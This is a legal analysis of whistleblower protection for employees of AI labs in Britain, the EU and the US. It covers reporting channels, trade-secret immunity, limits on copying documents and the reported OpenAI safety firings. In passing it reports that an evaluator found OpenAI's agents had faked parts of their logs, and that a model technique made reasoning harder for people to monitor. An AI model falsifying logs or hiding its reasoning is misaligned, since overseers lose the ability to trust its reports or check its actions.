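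Under section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a disclosure to an outsider counts as a disclosure to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised. This could matter to staff who work with outside evaluators. If a lab tells its British staff to raise concerns with an independent auditor, telling the auditor is as safe as telling a manager. The lab could still dispute whether a private message to the auditor was part of the procedure.

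No prescribed regulator is a good fit for frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, which might include building a dangerous model, but it mostly inspects workplaces. The Information Commissioner handles personal data, and Ofcom regulates online services. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, probably understands example A best, but it does not appear to be a prescribed regulator.

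Members of the House of Commons are prescribed persons for any subject assigned to another prescribed person. A researcher could tell an MP about a danger they reasonably believed fell within the Health and Safety Executive's remit, and would still be protected if that belief was mistaken. If the belief was unreasonable, the researcher would have to meet the stricter conditions of section 43G. The simplest reform would be to add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons, which ministers can do by order without a new act of Parliament.

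### Going public in the EU

EU employees can report internally or go straight to an authority. Article 15 of the Directive protects public disclosure in several situations, including when the employee has reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

An employee may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach could be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation, or would probably achieve little because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. Merely suspecting that officials are slow would not be enough.

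If a company is about to release a model with known gaps in its biological safeguards, that could present a risk of irreversible damage. The case would be even clearer if the company were releasing the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If the release is a year away, the employee would struggle to explain why they couldn't wait three months.

The Directive's preamble mentions elected officials and civil-society organisations, alongside the media, among those an employee might tell when making information public. A confidential message to a safety organisation is hard to class as public disclosure, because it puts nothing in the public domain. The organisation is not an authority either, so an employee who speaks privately to outside experts may be less certain of protection than one who has satisfied Article 15 and publishes.

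The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, is a more suitable official recipient for reports of AI Act breaches. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that lets people report in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office, all without giving their names. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national authorities.

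Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The engineer in example B and the employee in example C would therefore be reporting to a body that could act. The researcher in example A still has the problem that the model is not on the market.

### Telling the employer first in New York

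New York's section 740 protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, which includes members of Congress and of state legislatures. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The employee may skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
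- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem;
- the problem could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
- the employee reasonably believes that someone would suffer physical harm;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The rule makes sense for most concerns because a company can often fix a safety problem faster than the state can. It is less clear what counts as a reasonable chance to fix a problem when a release is four days away. The employee might argue that the danger is imminent, or ask the supervisor in writing whether the company will delay the release.

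Some managers will already have refused to act on a warning. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two employees had warned its executives about poor monitoring of new models in testing, months before the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers were relying on reporting by *The New York Times*. If that account is right, employees in New York who received that answer to such a warning would have had good grounds for going to a public body. California does not require employees to tell the company first.

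### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni, both researchers, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

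OpenAI's investigation reportedly began with an article in *The Information* on 1 September. The article described a technique used in the company's new Astra model that apparently improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays an account in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal messages. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of the chats with Greenblatt reportedly used disappearing messages.

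OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish its evidence or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

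Each of the three described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had opened a message by accident, which she reported within minutes. Balesni, who had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

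In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking to *The Information* and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded their job mandates. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Nobody outside the dispute knows what information, if any, the three shared without permission. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be a valuable trade secret, but the report does not establish that any of the three disclosed it. If the disappearing messages are gone, both sides may be unable to prove what they contained.

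Korbak breached no duty of confidence if he told METR only what OpenAI had authorised. The company could still have dismissed him, because an at-will employer can dismiss someone who has not breached any duty. The three might have a better claim if they had reported a violation of law or a catastrophic risk to a manager and were dismissed partly because of that report. California law would protect the internal report even if it did not protect their conversations with outsiders. It is not publicly known whether any of them made such a report.

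In a letter dated 29 October, House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers to their eleven sets of questions. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI replied or any of the three has brought a legal claim. By early October, California's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission had opened inquiries into OpenAI over security incidents and safety practices, but neither inquiry is known to cover the dismissals.

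### Whether outside safety organisations should count

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to external AI safety organisations, and thought the law probably should not protect them. He was speaking before the three fired researchers had published their accounts, and had no firm opinion on the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He added that a lack of legal protection did not make the firings right.

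Good reasons support his view. Any group can call itself a safety organisation, and its staff may later work for a rival lab. Officials usually face penalties for leaking a company's secrets, but a private researcher who has signed no confidentiality agreement may not. Employees could also choose whichever organisation was most likely to agree with them.

Koch, Turner and Scorah take a much harsher view of the dismissals. They point out that, two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. They argue that a voluntary system lets a company share what it wants and hide the rest. That criticism supports giving employees a way to correct what the company tells an evaluator. The 2024 right-to-warn letter went further and asked companies to include an independent expert organisation among the recipients of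 anonymous concerns.

The best argument for including these organisations is their expertise. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs, and an ordinary law-enforcement office might not have known where to look. But this does not justify protecting disclosures to every private group. Legislators could approve particular evaluators, require them to keep information secret and bar them from working for competitors. Employees could then approach them much as British workers approach a prescribed regulator. Bullock's objection would be weaker against such a short list, though somebody would have to exclude companies that depend on the labs for their income.

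### Whether the officials can act

In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services have separate roles. The emergency office receives companies' incident reports, and section 1102.5 also allows employees to tell it about a breach of law. But section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who tells the office about a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law.

LawAI found no clear authority for the emergency office to make a developer change its behaviour. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates SB 53, and in autumn 2026 Rob Bonta sent an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. But the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. In example A, the statute may therefore protect a researcher who reports to an official who cannot stop the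 release.

The officials may also need help understanding what they receive. LawAI recommends that both offices obtain specialist expertise and work closely together. An attorney general's office has plenty of lawyers who can read a safety framework and check whether a company skipped a test, but judging whether a test result means that a model could help make a weapon requires biologists and model evaluators. The state could borrow these experts from a university or an outside evaluator, under a promise of secrecy.

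LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the Attorney General or the emergency office to keep a whistleblower's report confidential or accept it anonymously. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, but its staff refer calls to whichever authority seems appropriate, so an employee may not know who will read the report. An employee with a dangerous test result might sensibly ask how the office will store it before sending anything.

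Britain's AI Security Institute has technical expertise but cannot order a company to withhold a model. A British worker can cite a regulator's failure to act as a reason for telling someone else, and Article 15 gives EU employees a similar argument. In California, the Attorney General's inability to help does not extend protection under section 1102.5 or section 1107.1 to disclosures made to the press or an outside organisation.

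## How much may be disclosed

An employee who has good evidence and picks the right recipient can still lose by disclosing too much. The English judge in *Saab* thought the detectives might have justified part of their disclosure if they had been selective, and the EU's whistleblower Directive gives no immunity for material that is not needed to reveal the breach. American judges similarly consider whether employees who copy files took more than they needed. How much is needed depends partly on the recipient. An official deciding whether to investigate a model may need the test scores, but a newspaper reader needs to know little more than that the model failed and the company kept quiet.

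### The federal immunity

The clearest American rule is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2018), which Congress added in 2016. It frees people from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. To rely on it for a report, an employee must meet three conditions:

- The recipient is a lawyer or a federal, state or local official.
- The employee makes the disclosure in confidence.
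- The employee makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents if the employee files the documents under seal, so that the public can't read them. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file any document containing it under seal.

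Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, a company that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, or certain legal fees from that employee. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose.

The section sets no page limit, but the word "solely" in effect limits how much an employee may disclose. If the engineer in example B sent the Attorney General the company's training plans along with the messages about the late incident report, it would be hard to explain how the plans helped to report a missed deadline.

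The third condition is a problem for the researcher in example A, because a dangerous test result is not a violation of law. If the researcher sends the full test report to the California Attorney General, section 1107.1 may forbid the company from retaliating, but the federal immunity may not apply. The researcher might then have to rely on the uncertain common-law privilege for disclosures about health and safety.

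There are two partial ways around this. First, the violation only has to be suspected, so a researcher with real grounds to think the company left the result out of its quarterly summary to the state could report that or ask a lawyer to investigate. A suspicion invented to gain the immunity would fail the "solely" test. Second, the rule on sealed filings does not mention a violation of law, so a researcher who sued after being fired could put the test report in a sealed complaint. Oddly, the filing would be safe, but showing the report to a lawyer beforehand might not be.

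### Using the immunity early in a case

Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985 and was a director of disability benefits. In September 2016 Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Over the next eight days he left the office with boxes and shopping bags of documents, sometimes after hours. He gave documents to his lawyer and did not return them. When Unum sued, he claimed the immunity and asked the court to dismiss the case.

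In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Judge Timothy Hillman of the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim on the basis of whistleblower immunity. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to support with facts. At that stage, the judge had to accept the company's version of events. Nobody had established what the papers contained, whether Loftus had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit of his own, and the judge found it unclear what violation he suspected.

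Judge Hillman ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day and to destroy their copies. He based this order on conversion (the civil wrong of taking someone else's property) rather than trade-secret law. Section 1833(b) does not cover conversion, so Loftus might have lost the documents even if Hillman had accepted his claim of immunity.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) objects that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers "the expense and strain of defending a trade secret lawsuit". The immunity loses much of its value if an employee has to litigate for months to prove it. But the judge faced a real problem, because if employees didn't have to prove the immunity, anyone caught with a box of files could end the case by saying that a lawyer had them.

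Loftus may also have chosen the wrong procedure. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* points out that the judge could consider only the employer's allegations on a motion to dismiss. Loftus might have done better if he had first filed an answer with his own account. An employee in a later case did satisfy the "solely" condition. An AI researcher could prepare by giving the lawyer a dated list of the documents that states the suspected violation each one helps to show.

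### Copying documents

Employees who copy files usually also face a claim for breach of contract, which the federal immunity does not cover either. The leading case in the western states is the Ninth Circuit's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at a military technology company, believed it was hiding inventions that the Army had a right to use. After learning that her job would end, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data so she could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government.

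Cafasso chose what to copy by file and folder names, without opening any of the documents. If something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The folders also contained confidential legal advice, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

The judges saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but didn't decide whether to adopt one, because no exception would have excused such "vast and indiscriminate" copying. They said an employee relying on such an exception would have to show why taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Cafasso's contact with government investigators did not help her. She also had to pay some of the company's legal fees.

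A single folder of logs from an AI test could easily exceed eleven gigabytes, so the size of the copy alone would be weak evidence that an employee took too much. A judge would probably care more about whether the employee had looked inside the folder and could explain why those logs were necessary.

Charles Erhart, the bank auditor whose reports to regulators the court protected, was more careful. He had emailed bank files to himself, printed audit reports and saved documents to a USB drive, but he said that every document related to a specific allegation and that he had opened each one as part of his job. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), a judge in the Southern District of California accepted that some exception to confidentiality should exist and left it to a jury to decide whether Erhart had needed the files. Erhart had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' Social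 Security numbers. The judge left that to the jury too, which could excuse it if Erhart had reasonably feared that the bank would destroy evidence.

At the 2022 trial, the jury rejected all six of the bank's claims that reached it, including breach of contract and computer fraud, and awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), but that decision is not a precedent and does not discuss whether he was entitled to copy the files.

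Erhart also faced a separate lawsuit from the bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, whose tax and bank records were among the files. A jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502, and the trial court then ordered Erhart to pay him about $1.3 million in legal fees. In December 2023, the California Court of Appeal reversed both awards in *Garrabrants v. Erhart* and sent the case back because the trial judge had given the jury wrong instructions.

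One of those instructions required Erhart to have believed that the documents would be lost or destroyed if he left them behind. The appeal court found no apparent basis for that requirement in California law. This should help AI employees, since a lab may have no plan to delete its test logs. But the appeal was about privacy and two criminal statutes, so a judge deciding a contract claim may still ask why the employee couldn't leave the files where they were.

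Courts disagree about how much copying to allow. One federal judge refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents merely because these might help them blow the whistle, while others have protected people who took only what was relevant. The cases that the *Erhart* judge compared in 2017 suggest that courts consider:

- **Relevance.** Each document should bear on the suspected wrongdoing.
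- **Selection.** The employee should have read the documents before taking them.
- **Access.** Files that an employee opens in the course of normal work are safer. In a 1996 case, a man lost protection after searching his supervisor's desk in the evening and copying a list that ranked staff for layoffs.
- **Reason.** In a 2016 case, a court accepted that a woman had forwarded documents to her home email because she reasonably feared that the company would shred them.
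- **Sharing.** The man with the layoff list showed it to a colleague who was on it, which had nothing to do with preserving evidence.
- **Other people's information.** Customers' data and other companies' secrets give the court more reason to enforce the agreement.

### The European exception

Article 5 of the EU's trade-secrets law, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), is broader than the American immunity. A court must dismiss the company's claim if the employee disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. This exception does not specify who may receive the disclosure. Article 5 has separate exceptions for freedom of expression and for workers who tell their representatives. In February 2016, before the EU adopted the Directive, German business federations complained in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that it would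 protect informants too strongly.

Because the wording lists illegal activity separately, "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" presumably include some lawful conduct. Recital 20, a passage in the preamble that helps judges interpret the law, is a little narrower and says that the misconduct an employee reveals should be directly relevant to the disclosure. A company could use this against anyone who publishes an entire archive to expose one bad decision. But the recital also allows courts to excuse an employee who had every reason to believe, in good faith, that the disclosure met the conditions.

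The EU's Court of Justice seems not to have given a leading judgment on how far these words extend beyond illegality. National judges could look to *Halet*, in which the Strasbourg court accepted that the public has an interest in conduct that is legal but reprehensible. On that reading, the company in example C committed misconduct when it skipped tests it had promised the public. Example A is harder, because a dangerous model is not misconduct in itself, though hiding it from people at risk might be. The researcher in example D would probably have to rely on freedom of expression.

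Article 5 deals only with civil claims. The Council of the European Union (2014) reports that governments negotiating the Directive wanted to keep control of their own criminal law. An employee might therefore defeat the company's lawsuit and still be prosecuted, as Halet was in Luxembourg. The whistleblower Directive's wider immunity may help, but mainly if the employee reported a breach of EU law.

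Britain's 2018 trade secrets regulations do not copy Article 5. They make it unlawful to disclose a trade secret if doing so is a breach of confidence, so the ordinary public-interest defence applies. An English judge would therefore ask the same questions about a trade secret as about any other confidence, including whether the employee disclosed more than the recipient needed.

### Criminal law, exports and state secrets

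An employee cannot be convicted of trade-secret theft for a confidential report that meets the conditions of section 1833(b). Other disclosures are trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act only if the employee intends someone other than the owner to profit. An employee who publishes a test result to warn people does not intend this. One who takes the training plans to a rival lab probably does, and a prosecutor might argue that someone who sells documents or posts a model's weights for others to use does too.

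The act's espionage offence carries up to fifteen years in prison. It applies to people who steal trade secrets intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the wording does not limit the benefit to money. A San Francisco researcher who sent Britain's AI Security Institute a test report full of trade secrets could conceivably commit this offence, and the federal immunity would not apply because the institute's staff are not American officials. A prosecution for warning an ally's safety testers seems unlikely, but a short summary without trade secrets would avoid the risk.

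Export-control law, which restricts sending some technical information abroad, could also apply. It can treat showing that information to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Whether a later rule covers weights is unconfirmed. Separate controls apply to technology for producing some dangerous pathogens, so a model's detailed answers about a biological weapon may be restricted even if its weights are not.

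Secrecy law matters mostly to staff who work on government projects, because only people with the right clearance may receive classified information. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it. If a model produced such information in a test, the researcher would need to ask a federal official how to deliver it before sending anything. Section 1833(b) gives no immunity from export-control or secrecy laws.

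### What the researcher in example A could hand over

The researcher has four kinds of material: a summary of the finding, the full test report, the model's dangerous answers, and access to the model's weights. The table shows how far the researcher could justify disclosing each, assuming the evidence is good. The entries are judgements, since no court has decided a case like this.

| Material | Official who can act | Outside specialist | Press |
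|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the finding | Yes, in most cases | Arguable in Britain, doubtful in the United States | Arguable in Europe, doubtful in the United States |
| Test report | The pages needed to check the summary | Extracts at most, under a promise of secrecy | Hard to justify |
| Dangerous answers | Only on request, through a secure channel | Very hard to justify | No |
| Model weights | Almost never | No | No |

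An employee could write a summary saying that an internal model gave usable advice on one stage of making a biological weapon in 3 of 20 runs, that its safeguards did not stop it, and that the company has told nobody outside. The employee would not name the pathogen or the stage. A rival could not copy anything from those facts and an attacker would learn little, though both would learn that such a model exists.

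The test report is more useful to an official, who needs to see how the researchers chose the questions, who graded the answers and how human experts scored in order to judge whether the test was any good. The official does not need to know how the company trained the model, so the researcher should remove any pages about training from the file.

The model's dangerous answers are the strongest evidence, but only the weights would be more harmful to leak. The researcher rarely needs to copy the answers, because it should be enough to tell the official where the company stores them. An official with investigative powers can demand them and have a government biologist read them in a secure room. Keeping a copy on a home laptop would make the researcher a security risk and give the company a fair reason to complain.

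Copying the weights is the hardest to defend. They are probably the company's most valuable secret, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. An official who wants to test the model can ask the company to run it on the company's computers. The researcher may worry that the company will quietly substitute a safer version, but recording the model's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, is a better precaution than copying the weights. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different hash, so the official could check that the company had supplied the right model.

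### Whether redaction weakens a warning

Whistleblowers can object that a careful disclosure is easy to ignore. A company can dismiss a two-sentence summary as a misunderstanding or say that the missing pages would have explained everything, and an employee who has promised not to show those pages will find that hard to answer. The judge in *Erhart* accepted that whistleblowers often need documents to support their claims. Documents also help staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission see which tips deserve attention, and its whistleblower programme received more than 3,200 tips in the 2013 financial year.

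An employee does not have to disclose everything at once. Erhart began by telephoning his bank's main regulator, which arranged a meeting and asked him to bring his files. Before the meeting, he sent the regulator documents and a summary of ten to fifteen pages. The request gave him a much stronger argument that the documents were necessary, because it came from the agency that had to assess his allegations. An AI researcher could also start with a short summary that lists what it leaves out and why, then wait for such a request before disclosing more.

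The researcher also has to redact honestly. An official can still judge the test if the names of pathogens are removed, but removing the reassuring results would make the report misleading.

Disclosing in stages works less well when the company is about to delete its records, though an official who is told in time may be able to order the company to keep them. Staged disclosure works worst with the press. A journalist can't compel the company to produce the report, so an editor may refuse to print an alarming summary without seeing documents the researcher could not lawfully show.
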